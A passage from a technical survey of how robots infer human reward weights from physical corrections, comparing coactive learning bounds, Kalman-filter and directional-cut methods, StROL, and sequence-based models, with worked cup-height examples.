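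The proof requires the robot's own trajectory to score at least as high as the corrected one under the robot's current weights. This condition can fail because Baxter and PR2 chose the best of a random sample of trajectories, and a path corrected by hand may not be in that sample. The corrected path could therefore score higher under the current weights, in which case the problem is that the planner's search missed a better path rather than that a weight was wrong.

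### People who can only make local repairs

*Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) addresses the many planning problems in which neither the machine nor the expert can find the best solution. In these problems, it makes little sense to measure a correction by how much of the gap to the best solution it closes. The paper's expert makes small repairs one at a time, such as reconnecting two legs of a delivery route, and stops when no further repair seems worth the effort.

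They replace α with a threshold κ, the smallest gain in reward for which the expert will make a repair. They also assume that no single repair could improve the machine's solution under its current weights. Finally, the machine must score its own solution above the expert's. If it doesn't, it can go back through the sequence of repairs to the last version it scored below its own and learn from that instead.

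The goal changes as well. Goetschalckx and colleagues limit the number of repairs the expert has to make, rather than the regret. If *C*ₜ is the number of repairs in round *t*, the ordinary perceptron guarantees

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t C_t \le \frac{2R\,|w^*|}{\kappa\sqrt{T}}$$

A small change does much better. If the learner multiplies each update by *C*ₜ, so that a solution needing five repairs moves the weights five times as far, the squared length of the weights grows by at most 4*R*²*C*ₜ² per round, while their agreement with *w*\* grows by at least κ*C*ₜ². The same argument as before then gives

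$$\sum_t C_t \ \le\ \sum_t C_t^2 \ \le\ \frac{4R^2|w^*|^2}{\kappa^2}$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain *T*. With *R* = |*w*\*| = 1 and κ = 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 repairs, however long the machine runs. The ordinary perceptron's bound allows 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound on regret, because each correction in that example gains only 2/√*T*, or 0.02 when there are 10,000 rounds, and an expert with a threshold of 0.1 wouldn't make it. The expert is guaranteed to stop correcting eventually, but the final solution may not be good, because the machine can end up with one that no small repair would improve but a complete redesign would.

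Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the learners with simulated experts on four problems: finding paths, planning tours for one salesperson, planning tours for several, and ranking web pages. Weighting updates by effort usually helped, particularly when the expert could see a feature that the learner could not. It hurt when the first few solutions needed many repairs, because those rounds changed the weights too much. In the ranking problem, limiting the expert to between 5 and 15 repairs per round removed most of the disadvantage. Early updates could also be too large for a robot whose first attempts are terrible and whose owner pushes it a lot on the first day.

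### Keeping only the direction

All of these methods use the point where the correction ended, so a person who overshoots can mislead the robot. Suppose the ideal height is 50 centimetres and the person pushes the mug from 60 down to 35. The mug was 10 centimetres too high and is now 15 too low, so the corrected trajectory is worse than the original, even though the person was right to lower the mug.

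The risk increases as the robot improves. A downward push from 60 centimetres brings the mug closer to 50 if it is shorter than 20 centimetres, but a push from 52 must be shorter than 4 centimetres to do so.

In 2022 Wanxin Jin and colleagues proposed a method that avoids this, in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*. The robot ignores how far the person pushed and assumes only that the reward would rise if the robot began to move in that direction. For a push in a given direction, let *h* list the rate at which each feature starts to change. With a weighted sum of features, the reward then starts to change at the rate *w*\* · *h*, so the assumption is

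$$w^*\cdot h > 0$$

This condition splits the space of possible weights in two along a flat boundary, and the robot discards one side. The boundary passes through the robot's current estimate because the robot had already planned the best trajectory for that estimate. A tiny change to that trajectory in any direction leaves its score the same, so *w*ₜ · *h* is zero.

Each correction cuts the region of weights still possible through the robot's current estimate, so the robot should place that estimate where any cut will remove a lot of the region. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. A cut there removes at least 1/*d* of its volume, where *d* is the number of weights. With five weights, at most 80 per cent of the volume remains after one correction, 11 per cent after ten and just over 1 per cent after twenty. The true weights are always in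 the part that remains, as long as every push points the right way.

The set of weights consistent with the corrections can have a small volume and still be long and thin. If no push separates two features, the robot may learn almost everything about the weights except how those two compare. The method is less sensitive than the perceptron to the size of a correction, but it handles a wrong direction worse, because a single push in the wrong direction permanently rules out the true weights, whereas in the perceptron it only adds slack.

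Jin and colleagues tested their method in numerical examples, in two games where people corrected a simulated robot arm and a simulated quadrotor, and on a real quadrotor. Players succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections than with the existing methods used for comparison. These results apply to tasks in which a person taps a key to mean "left" or "higher". Someone holding a robot arm may find it harder to push in exactly one direction.

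### How much optimal feedback is worth

A related field, online inverse linear optimisation, studies almost the same problem with a stronger assumption. In each round, the learner sees a set of options and recommends one, then observes which option the person chose. The person's reward is again a weighted sum, but the standard assumption is that they chose the best option in the set. This treats each choice as an optimal demonstration, and it has led to much faster learning when the number of features *d* is fixed.

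Early methods guaranteed total regret that grew with √*T*, like the perceptron's. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gave an efficient method whose total regret grows only with *d* ln *T*. For five features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 46 instead of 100, ignoring constants. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) then removed the dependence on *T*, with total regret proportional to *d*. Later the same month, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) reduced this to √*d*, which no learner can beat by more than a constant factor. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) reached the same rate with a practical running time.

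These rates are consistent with Shivaswamy and Joachims's lower bound, where the number of features equals the number of rounds, so √*d* equals √*T*.

People's choices are often not optimal, which weakens this argument for treating corrections as optimal. Sakaue and colleagues point out that if someone's choices have nothing to do with what they want, no learner can find the best option. They therefore measure regret against the options the person chose. Their regret bound gains a term that grows with the square root of the person's cumulative suboptimality, which is the total reward the person gave up by not choosing the best option each time.

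Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization*, sharpened this in November. Let *G* be the greatest distance between the features of two options in a set, and let *W* measure the size of the space of possible weights, which is about √*d* when the weights lie in a ball of radius 1. If *D* is the person's cumulative suboptimality and *c* is a constant, the total reward by which the person's choices beat the learner's is at most

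$$c\,\bigl(GW + \sqrt{GW\,D}\bigr)$$

This bound applies to coactive learning under conditions close to the perceptron's. The corrected trajectory must be one the robot could have planned, the robot must plan the best trajectory for its current weights, and the person's weights must stay fixed. The only added condition is that the robot must know a limit on the size of the person's weights. This is a minor restriction because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory is best.

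Now suppose the corrections are strictly alpha-informative, and call the total regret against the best trajectories *Q*. The corrections gain at least α*Q*, so they leave at most (1 − α)*Q* unclaimed, and *D* is no larger than that. Substituting both into the bound gives

$$\alpha Q \ \le\ c\,\bigl(GW + \sqrt{GW(1-\alpha)\,Q}\bigr)$$

The left side grows in proportion to *Q* and the right side only with its square root, so *Q* cannot exceed a constant multiple of *GW*/α². This limit does not depend on the number of rounds, so total regret stays bounded even if each correction closes only a tenth of the gap.

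The theorem behind the bound gives an even better result, because it replaces *D* with a quantity that is zero whenever each correction is at least as good as the robot's trajectory, even if the correction is far from the best. The total gain is then at most *cGW*, and *Q* is at most *cGW*/α. Sakaue notes in the paper on the tight bound that the guarantee from Cai and colleagues also covers people who match or improve on the recommendation.

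The constants are small enough to compare with the perceptron. For feature vectors and weights of length at most 1, the simplest version of Sakaue's November algorithm limits the total gain to 40⌈√*d*⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With five features, this limit is 120, so the total regret is at most 120/α. The table compares the average regret that each method guarantees after 10,000 rounds of strictly α-informative corrections.

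| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| November 2026 algorithm, five features | 0.024 | 0.12 |

The newer guarantee becomes the better one only after 3,600 rounds, so it has no practical advantage for the few dozen corrections a person might give. It matters to the argument between the two readings because it shows that a learner can achieve the fast rates by assuming only that people don't make things worse. Those rates had seemed to depend on assuming that people choose the best option. In these bounds, that stronger assumption gives an improvement of only a factor of 1/α.

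If some corrections lower the reward by a total of *H*, the same theorem limits the overall gain to *c*(*GW* + √(*GW* · *H*)). A push that stops at 40 centimetres when the person wanted 20 adds nothing to *H*, but one that lowers the mug by the right amount while swinging it over a laptop may add a lot.

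## The case for reading a correction as uncertain, unfinished evidence

Most of the learners described so far keep only one set of weights after each correction, which can hide how little the correction established. If a push moves a coffee-carrying arm away from both a laptop and the table beside it, the preference perceptron lowers the weights on both and treats both changes as equally well supported. On the third reading, the robot should remember which explanations of the push are still possible, so that it can look for corrections that would distinguish between them or act carefully until one arrives.

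### A filter that records doubt

A Kalman filter tracks a quantity that can't be measured directly, such as an aircraft's exact position, from a series of noisy measurements. Losey and O'Malley showed how to turn the perceptron's update into a Kalman filter. The hidden quantity is the person's list of weights, θ, and each measurement is the list of features of a corrected trajectory.

The filter needs two assumptions. The first is about how the weights change between corrections:

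$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + m_t$$

Here *m*ₜ is a small random change with an average of zero and covariance *M*. It allows for people who don't know exactly what they want. The second assumption is about how the weights lead to a correction:

$$\phi(\xi_h) = \phi(\xi^*(\theta_t)) + n_t$$

The corrected trajectory is ξₕ, and ξ\*(θₜ) is the trajectory the person was aiming for. The error *n*ₜ has mean zero and covariance *N*, and it arises because guiding an arm with many joints is difficult.

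The robot stores its best estimate of the weights and a covariance matrix *P*. The diagonal of *P* holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries show how errors in different weights are linked. Each correction leads to three calculations:

1. The robot works out a matrix *H*, which shows how much each feature of the best trajectory would change if each weight changed slightly. If the laptop is far from the path, its entries are close to zero.
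2. It computes the gain matrix, *K* = (*P* + *M*)*H*ᵀ[*H*(*P* + *M*)*H*ᵀ + *N*]⁻¹. The gain is large when the robot is unsure and the scene is informative, and small when corrections are noisy.
3. It updates the estimate and the covariance:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + K\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi)], \qquad P_{t+1} = (I - KH)(P + M)$$

This is the perceptron's update with the matrix *K* in place of the learning rate. A learning rate is a single number, so it can change a weight only if the push changed that weight's feature, while *K* can also change the other weights.

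An invented example shows why that helps. Each feature is the share of the path that passes over an object. The robot starts with weights of 0 on the laptop and the table and a variance of 1 for each. The person's true weights are −1 and 0, so they don't mind the table. In the first scene, any path that avoids one object also avoids the other (every entry of *H* is 1), and a push takes the arm off both. With a noise variance of 1 and no drift, the filter sets both weights to −0.4. The variance of each falls to 0.6, and the covariance between them becomes −0.4. The robot now has a fair estimate of the sum of the two weights, but it has learned nothing about how to split that sum between them.

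The next scene has a laptop but no table. Too much of the robot's path still passes over the laptop, so the person pushes the robot further away. The filter lowers the laptop's weight to about −0.63. It also raises the table's weight to −0.25, because if the laptop explains more of the first push, the table must explain less. The perceptron would not have changed the table's weight until the person corrected the robot near a table again.

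In this example, the first push leaves the two variances equal, so it can't by itself make the robot confident about the laptop and unsure about the table. For the variances to differ, the robot needs other evidence, such as an earlier correction or a path that responds more to one weight than to the other.

The matrix *H* is only a local, straight-line approximation, so it doesn't capture how a small change in a weight can switch the best path from one side of an obstacle to the other. In their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used a version called the unscented Kalman filter, which evaluates several sets of weights instead of relying on a slope.

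### Choosing scenes that settle the doubt

The formula for the new covariance doesn't include the correction, so the robot can calculate how much a scene would reduce its uncertainty before the person makes one. In Losey and O'Malley's method, the robot compares the available scenes and picks the one that would leave the smallest covariance matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

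After the first push in the example, the matrix has a size of 1.02. Another correction in the same scene would reduce it only to 1.01. The robot should instead ask for a correction in the scene with just the laptop, which would reduce it to 0.72.

In Losey and O'Malley's simulated examples, the robot chose where the laptop stood or where the arm started. It started the arm between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when it was less sure about the table. The best scenes were ones where a small change in the weights would change the features a lot.

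This method suits training in a simulator, where the robot can put the laptop anywhere. In a kitchen, the robot may be able to choose only its own starting position. The method also plans just one correction ahead, so it can miss a pair of scenes that would be more informative together.

Ngui and colleagues instead keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects until that motion is acceptable. Since the arm's path and posture stay the same, only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a cup that didn't matter. None of the models could tell from movements of the arm that the laptop was the reason for them. When the edits moved the laptop away, one model learned something close to the right feature. The researchers generated all the edits themselves, so it's still unclear whether ordinary users would think to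 move the laptop, or would want to.

### Planning for the worst plausible weights

When nobody is available to correct the robot, it can use its uncertainty to plan carefully. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, planning for the highest average reward doesn't use that uncertainty. Averaging the reward over the plausible weights gives the same plan as using the average weights, so the covariance of the weights has no effect.

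Losey and O'Malley have the robot build a small set Γ of plausible weights. It contains the current estimate and, for each of the *k* features, two more sets of weights that lie one standard deviation away from the estimate in opposite directions. With two features, that makes five. A cautious robot then picks the trajectory with the best worst case:

$$\xi = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma}\ \gamma\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

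This is hard to compute for an arm with many joints, so the method reverses the order. The robot finds the best trajectory for each set of weights in Γ, records its reward, and plans for the set whose best trajectory has the lowest reward.

The shortcut can give a different answer from the original rule. Suppose the robot has two candidate sets of weights, A and B. Going left around a vase scores 5 under A and 0 under B, going right scores 0 under A and 4 under B, and a longer route scores 3 under both. The original rule picks the longer route. With the shortcut, the best reward is 5 under A and 4 under B, so the robot plans for B and goes right, which scores 0 if A is correct. The shortcut works better when the only question is whether something is bad, as with the table.

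The worst-case approach comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which used it for robots whose designers had written an incomplete reward function. The paper points out that the answer can depend on where each feature's zero is set. This problem also affects corrections.

After two corrections in the example, the table's weight is −0.25 with a variance of 0.5, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly −0.96 to 0.46. A path over the table could score −0.96, while a path that avoids it always scores 0, so the cautious robot avoids the table. Suppose the designer had instead defined the feature as the share of the path that is *not* over the table. The weight would then range from −0.46 to 0.96. Avoiding the table could score −0.46 and crossing it would always score 0, so the robot would cross. Somebody therefore has to choose a reference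 path to compare rewards with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results from the average features of the training environment, but they expect the right choice to vary by situation.

A robot that avoids whatever it is uncertain about will avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. In Losey and O'Malley's story, the robot without a covariance, which doesn't track its uncertainty, wrongly avoids the table because of one ambiguous push. The cautious robot has a better reason to avoid the table, but it still doesn't carry the coffee across it as the person wanted. I think the stronger argument for recording doubt is that it helps the robot get better corrections.

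### People who don't behave as the filter assumes

Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that the filter models people in a way analogous to noisy optimal demonstrations, but they test it in simulation with users who break that assumption. A robot arm carries coffee near a laptop and a table, in 48 possible scenes. The simulated user finds the point on the robot's path that is furthest from where they want it and moves only that point towards its ideal position, so the errors are biased rather than random.

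Losey and O'Malley compared the perceptron with the filter on scenes drawn at random, repeating each simulation 100 times. They did only one run of the version that chose its own scenes, because its choices involve no chance. To make the comparison fair, they set the perceptron's learning rate to the average of the diagonal entries in the filter's gain matrices. The filter still learned faster, measured both by how close its weights came to the true ones and by regret. Choosing scenes helped most when the robot began with one weight nearly right and no information about the other.

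The filter can handle half-finished corrections because its update uses the difference between the corrected and planned trajectories. A push that goes only part of the way still moves the weights in the right direction, but not far enough. However, the covariance shrinks as if the person had completed the correction.

Suppose a filter tracks the ideal height of a mug directly. The robot starts at 60 centimetres, the ideal is 20, and the robot's initial uncertainty and the expected error in each correction are both 40 centimetres. With no drift, the uncertainty after ten corrections is always about 12 centimetres, whatever the person does. The actual error depends on how much of the remaining gap each push closes:

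| Share of the gap closed by each push | Error after ten pushes | Uncertainty the robot reports |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.6 cm | 12 cm |
| Half | 13 cm | 12 cm |
| A tenth | 33 cm | 12 cm |

In the last case the robot has barely moved towards the right height and is nearly three standard deviations from it. Some drift in the weights would help by keeping the gain from shrinking towards zero. But the filter's main advantage is that it estimates its own uncertainty, and timid corrections make that estimate too low. Losey and O'Malley measured error and regret, which don't show whether the covariance was accurate. They also simulated every user and tested only one pair of true weights.

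Other methods record doubt by keeping the whole region of weights that are still possible. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) cuts this region with each correction, much as Jin and colleagues did, and can detect when learning has failed because no weights fit. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) makes similar cuts using comparisons between trajectories, even though some of the comparisons may be wrong.

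Another option is a particle filter, which keeps a list of separate guesses and a probability for each. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses one to help a person who is steering a robot towards an unknown goal. The list can change during the task, so opening an oven can add "put food in the oven" to the guesses. A list can also represent a belief that the person cares about either the laptop or the table but probably not both. A Kalman filter's belief has only one peak, so its best estimate would fall between the two.

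### Pushes that make sense only together

The Kalman filter assumes that the error in each correction is unrelated to the errors in the others. This assumption fits poorly when someone is halfway through a repair, like the person whose first push squeezed the grocery bag and whose second push undid the squeeze.

Li and colleagues therefore give the whole series of pushes one score. After each push, the robot works out the trajectory that would result, by spreading the push smoothly along its path. If ξₜ is the trajectory after push *t* and *a*ₜ is the force of that push, the score for *K* pushes is

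$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\rho^{K-t}R(\xi_t)\ -\ \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{K}|a_t|^2$$

The first sum adds up the reward of every trajectory along the way, because people won't crush the groceries just to finish in fewer pushes. The number ρ sets how much the earlier trajectories count. With ρ = 0.5 and three pushes, the three trajectories count for 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The second sum subtracts the person's effort, so weights that would have made some of the pushes unnecessary become less likely.

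The probability of the series is proportional to exp(*D*). To turn this into an actual probability, the robot would have to add up exp(*D*) over every series of pushes the person could have made, which is impractical. Li and colleagues replace that total with its largest term, a simplified form of Laplace's method:

$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K \mid \theta) \approx \exp\bigl(D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)\bigr)$$

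*D*\* is the highest score that anyone with those weights could have reached in *K* pushes, and the approximate likelihood depends on how far the person fell short of it. Suppose two pushes score 3 under weights that protect the bag, and the best possible pair would have scored 3.5. The approximate likelihood is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Under weights that favour squeezing, the same pushes might score 5, but a person who wanted the bag squeezed could have scored 9 by pushing the same arm twice. The likelihood is then exp(−4), or about 0.02, so the second set of weights is a much worse explanation even though it gives the pushes a higher score.

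Using only the largest term leaves out the other series that would have been almost as good, so weights that allow many such series will seem more likely than they should.

Finding *D*\* is slow because the robot has to search over both the timing and the force of every push. Li and colleagues try random timings and optimise the forces for each. They do this for each candidate set of weights before the task begins and store the results, so during the task the robot only has to score the pushes it receives.

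Li and colleagues tested the method with nine people and two real robot arms carrying a bag. Each person corrected the robot in five episodes, and the robot had to decide which of three reward functions the person was teaching. The study compared scoring the whole sequence of pushes with scoring each push separately and with using only the final trajectory.

| What the robot learned from | Correct reward identified | Episodes out of 45 |
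|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82.2% | 37 |
| Each push separately | 31.1% | 14 |
| The final trajectory only | 53.3% | 24 |

Scoring pushes separately was no better than guessing at random, which would be right a third of the time. In some episodes it favoured the right reward at first, then moved away from it as more pushes came in. The final trajectory did better, but it was never completely right. Some stretches avoided the obstacle and others held the bag properly, but none did both.

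In an online study, 15 people corrected simulated robots moving across a screen. The final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections with one robot, but much less informative with two robots that had to stay in formation. So the advantage of using the whole sequence comes from tasks where the person can't fix one thing without disturbing another. The researchers also told participants which preferences to teach and showed them the desired behaviour. The robot only had to choose among three prepared rewards, which is much easier than finding a person's weights in a continuous space, where it couldn't store *D*\* for every possibility.

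### Changing the learning rule

Instead of measuring doubt during the task, a designer can prepare the learning rule for bad corrections in advance. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, start from a rule much like the perceptron's and ask which pushes would bring its estimate closer to the true weights. If *e* is the difference between the true weights and the estimate, *g* is the change the rule proposes and η is the learning rate, the estimate gets closer whenever

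$$\eta\,|g|^2 < 2\,e\cdot g$$

The change must point roughly the right way and not be too large. With a single weight whose true value is 1 and an estimate of 0, any increase of less than 2 helps. If someone pushes too hard and the rule adds 2.5, the estimate ends up further from the true value than it started. Mehta and colleagues describe a robot that alternates between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because its user keeps overcorrecting.

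StROL adds a second term, produced by a neural network, to the proposed change. The designer supplies a prior describing people's likely preferences and a model of the mistakes they make. Before the robot meets anyone, the training program uses these to sample true weights and faulty pushes, and adjusts the network so that the condition holds as strongly as possible on average. The added term can never be larger than the original change, so at most it can cancel or double the change, but not reverse its direction.

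The table gives the mean regret of a simulated robot arm over 100 simulated people, as reported in VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, the project's code repository. Noise and bias are percentages of the largest possible push.

| Simulated people | Original rule | One weight at a time | Ignoring pushes the features can't explain | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training (25% noise) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
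| 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Preferences the prior did not expect | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL almost eliminates regret when people behave as the designer predicted, and its regret is still clearly lower than the other methods' when people are much clumsier. The differences in the last row are not statistically significant. A network trained without the original rule had a regret of 3.69 under the training conditions, so much of StROL's low regret still comes from that simple rule.

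Twelve people then taught a real arm to carry a cup near a plate and a pitcher. StROL's average regret was 1.03, compared with 2.42 for the rule that ignores unexplained pushes and 4.90 for the rule that updates one weight at a time. People also spent less time correcting it, averaging 1.4 seconds compared with 2.2 and 2.5. The prior covered two of the three tasks, and each participant watched the ideal trajectory before teaching it.

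The prior is also the main weakness. A network trained on two kinds of customer will tend to shift its estimate of a third kind's preferences towards one of those two, and Mehta and colleagues warn that a large enough added term would stop people from teaching the robot anything unexpected. StROL also gives the robot a single estimate with no measure of confidence, so the robot can't detect when a customer is of the third kind.

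Recent work applies the same caution about what a correction means to robots that learn actions directly. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the robot uses a person's corrections to find a few coordinated joint movements worth trying, and the typical size of each, rather than copying the corrections. It then experiments within those limits and uses the task reward to choose which adjustments to keep. The method needs a reward the robot can measure for itself, which exists for closing a box but not for someone's preferred height for a mug.

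### Evidence from before and after the push

A robot that treats a correction as partial evidence has reason to look for other evidence around it, such as when the person chose to step in. Wang and colleagues found that a model using seven aspects of the robot's motion was better at predicting whether and when people would intervene than a model using only path efficiency. People seem to react to more than a fall in reward, so the standard choice formula leaves out part of the decision.

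Wang and Fitzgerald drew comparisons from the period before the push. They assumed that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse, so each moment was slightly better than the next. They also compared the corrected path with the planned one at 30 matching points, instead of comparing the whole paths once. The table shows the distance between the robot's estimate of the goal and the true goal, so lower is better. Training used the true goals.

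| Comparisons used | Distance from the true goal distribution |
|---|---|
| Corrected path against planned path, as a whole | 0.70 |
| Corrected path against planned path, at 30 points | 0.07 |
| Each moment before the push against the next | 0.16 |

The robot learned more about the goal from the seconds before the correction than from a single comparison of the corrected path with the planned one. Assuming that the robot's behaviour had steadily worsened before the correction worked better than the more elaborate assumption that it had improved, peaked and then declined.

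The robot can also ask the person for more information. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), it looks for features that the person's teaching neglected. It compares how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations with how much it varies for simulated robots that either take the feature into account or ignore it. The robot then names the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper from the same group, builds on this work, but its robot shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better.

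To choose the questions, the robot summarises its belief about the weights as an estimate and a covariance, as a Kalman filter does, and then edits that belief. It keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well. It discards its estimates for the neglected features and starts again from complete uncertainty about them. It sets the weights of features that seem irrelevant close to zero. It then asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, which is usually about a neglected feature.

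In simulation, the edited belief raised the reward by 13 per cent after five questions, compared with the usual method of choosing questions. Without the edits, the summary did worse than the full distribution it replaced, so the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about features the person hadn't attended to. A Kalman filter would keep that evidence, because it counts every feature change in a push as a measurement, including changes the person didn't notice.

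Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The edited belief and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about each improved the result, and they worked best together. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself. In the simulations, when only one feature was in doubt, an explanation telling the person to concentrate on it helped for the first few questions. After that the results got worse, because the answers no longer carried any information about how to balance that feature against the others.

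Merker and colleagues also compared their participants with a separate group who had taught a robot by moving its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, scoring 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire against 31.7 for moving the arm. The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant, and most of it disappeared when the researchers left out physical effort.

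## What it costs to treat a pushed trajectory as the best one

Suppose a robot carries a cup 0.80 metres above a table and a person wants it at 0.20 metres. The loss is the squared distance from that height, so it starts at 0.36. Each time the person pushes the cup down, they close a third of the remaining gap and let go, so the first push ends at 0.60 metres.

If the robot treats this push as a demonstration, it carries the cup at 0.60 metres next time, for a loss of 0.16. The second push covers a third of the remaining 0.40 metres and ends at 0.467. The robot now has two different examples, and the single height that fits them best is their average, 0.533, which still gives a loss of 0.111.

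A robot that treats the first push as a comparison starts by assuming that every height between 0 and 1 metre is equally likely. If 0.60 is better than 0.80, the ideal is closer to 0.60, and so below the midpoint, 0.70. The robot's estimate is the average of the heights still possible, 0.35, which gives a loss of 0.0225. The next push, from 0.35 to 0.30, rules out everything above 0.325. The estimate falls to 0.1625 and the loss to 0.0014, nearly 80 times smaller than the copying robot's.

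The copying robot does badly partly because it never drops its early examples. After ten pushes its average is still 0.40, and each further halving of the gap takes about eight times as many pushes. If it copied only the latest push, it would be at 0.21 after ten. But then it couldn't average several pushes to reduce noise.

Now suppose the person pushes the cup all the way to 0.20. The copying robot immediately gets the ideal height right. The comparing robot learns only that the ideal is below 0.50, so it estimates 0.25. After a second complete push, from 0.25 to 0.20, it infers that the ideal is below 0.225 and lowers its estimate to 0.1125, which is further from 0.20. It ignores that both pushes stopped at the same height, which is the most useful fact about them.

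In this example, copying the first push is better only if the push covers more than eight ninths of the gap. That figure depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior averages 0.50, so it pulls the comparing robot down towards the ideal whatever the person does. If the ideal were 0.60 instead, a push covering a third of the gap would end at 0.733. Copying it would leave a loss of 0.018, while comparing would give an estimate of 0.383 and a loss of 0.047.

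A robot that knew this person always covered a third of the gap could do better than either. It would multiply the first push by three to get 0.60, then subtract that from 0.80, which gives exactly 0.20. The endpoint of an incomplete push is therefore still useful evidence, and the losses come from wrong assumptions about how much of the gap the push covered.

### Better than its neighbours

Mehta and Losey's robot, which compares a correction with slightly distorted copies of it, uses the endpoint without assuming that it is the best place of all. It learns a reward function *R* that ranks the corrected segment ξ_c above both the original segment ξ_r and the distorted copies, ξ̂_c. For one correction, training minimises

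$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\xi_c)-R(\xi_r)\bigr)\ -\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(\xi_c)-R(\hat\xi_c)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a difference in reward into the probability of preferring the first segment, and 𝔼 averages over the distortions. The robot makes each distortion by adding random noise and spreading it smoothly along the path. The first term expresses the improvement reading, and the second expresses a local version of the demonstration reading.

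In the cup example, the distortions might be heights of 0.58 and 0.62. If the reward falls off evenly around one ideal height, 0.60 can have a higher reward than both only if the ideal is between 0.59 and 0.61. With a single peak, the best height nearby is also the best height overall, so this reading gives nearly the same answer as copying.

Mehta and Losey's reward comes from an ensemble of three neural networks and can have several peaks. After the second push, the networks can score 0.467 above 0.60 while still scoring 0.60 above its immediate neighbours. The robot then plans for the higher peak, so the old correction doesn't pull the plan back as it would in an average. But nothing leads the networks to 0.20, because no comparison has included it.

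Mehta and Losey illustrate the same problem with a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table. Every demonstration stops short of it, and collecting more won't help. They suggest combining demonstrations with preferences, since a person who can't push the arm that far can still watch two trajectories and pick the one that gets there.

Their experiments provide less evidence about the two readings than the list of rival learners suggests. In the first, 15 simulated people each gave six teaching inputs to a robot arm carrying coffee. The learner that used demonstrations, corrections and preferences together had lower regret than versions that used only one or two of them. It did about as well as a method from Jeon and colleagues that was given all the features in advance. With corrections alone, it did only about as well as behaviour cloning from six full demonstrations.

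Fifteen real people then taught the arm, five on each of three tasks. The combined learner had lower regret than an inverse reinforcement learning method and a method designed for Atari games. It clearly beat behaviour cloning on only one task, keeping the arm away from the person. Participants could have corrected the behaviour-cloning robot, but after two demonstrations it was so far off that they chose to keep demonstrating the whole task. So this study compared mixed teaching with repeated demonstrations, and didn't compare two interpretations of the same push.

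In a third experiment, which is closer to the question, ten simulated people gave a robot one demonstration and 19 corrections. Mehta and Losey compared their learner with a coactive learner based on feature weights. They also tested FERL, which first learns missing features from extra demonstrations.

| What the robot knew in advance | Unified learner against the coactive learner | Unified learner against FERL |
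|---|---|---|
| Every relevant feature | Similar on two tasks, worse on one | Similar on one task, worse on two |
| Only the distance to the goal | Better on two tasks, similar on one | Better on all three |
| No features | Better on all three | Better on all three |

Mehta and Losey's local comparisons gave no advantage when the robot had the right list of features. When the list was incomplete, a neural network could represent things the weights couldn't. The simulated people also gave corrections that optimised their true reward, and none stopped a third of the way, so the experiment didn't test the case in which copying a correction works worst.

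### Keeping the behaviour the person rejected

A copying robot usually discards what it was doing before the push. Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons (2025), in *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, tested whether keeping it helps. Their robot, at Penn State, represents a task by how much time the arm should spend in each position. It summarises every trajectory as a list of numbers (Fourier coefficients) and takes a weighted average:

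$$\phi_k = \sum_j w_j\,c_{k,j}$$

Here *c* is the *k*th number for trajectory *j*, and *w* is that trajectory's weight. Weights are positive for good examples and negative for examples of what to avoid. The robot moves so that its numbers match the average.

A negative weight on the original trajectory can make up for a push that stops short. Suppose a robot using this rule stored only average height, with a weight of 1.5 on the corrected height and −0.5 on the original. After the push from 0.80 to 0.60, its target would be 0.90 − 0.40, or 0.50, which is lower than where the person stopped. That helps if the ideal is 0.20. But if the person had pushed all the way to 0.20, the same weights would give a target of −0.10, which is inside the table.

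Pang and colleagues compared three ways of using a correction. The first added the corrected path as a good example. The second also added the robot's behaviour up to the push as a bad example, and the third extended that bad example with the next 1.5 seconds of the robot's original plan. In one task, the robot had to deliver a cup without tilting it. After five full demonstrations and no corrections, it tilted the cup by more than 20 degrees.

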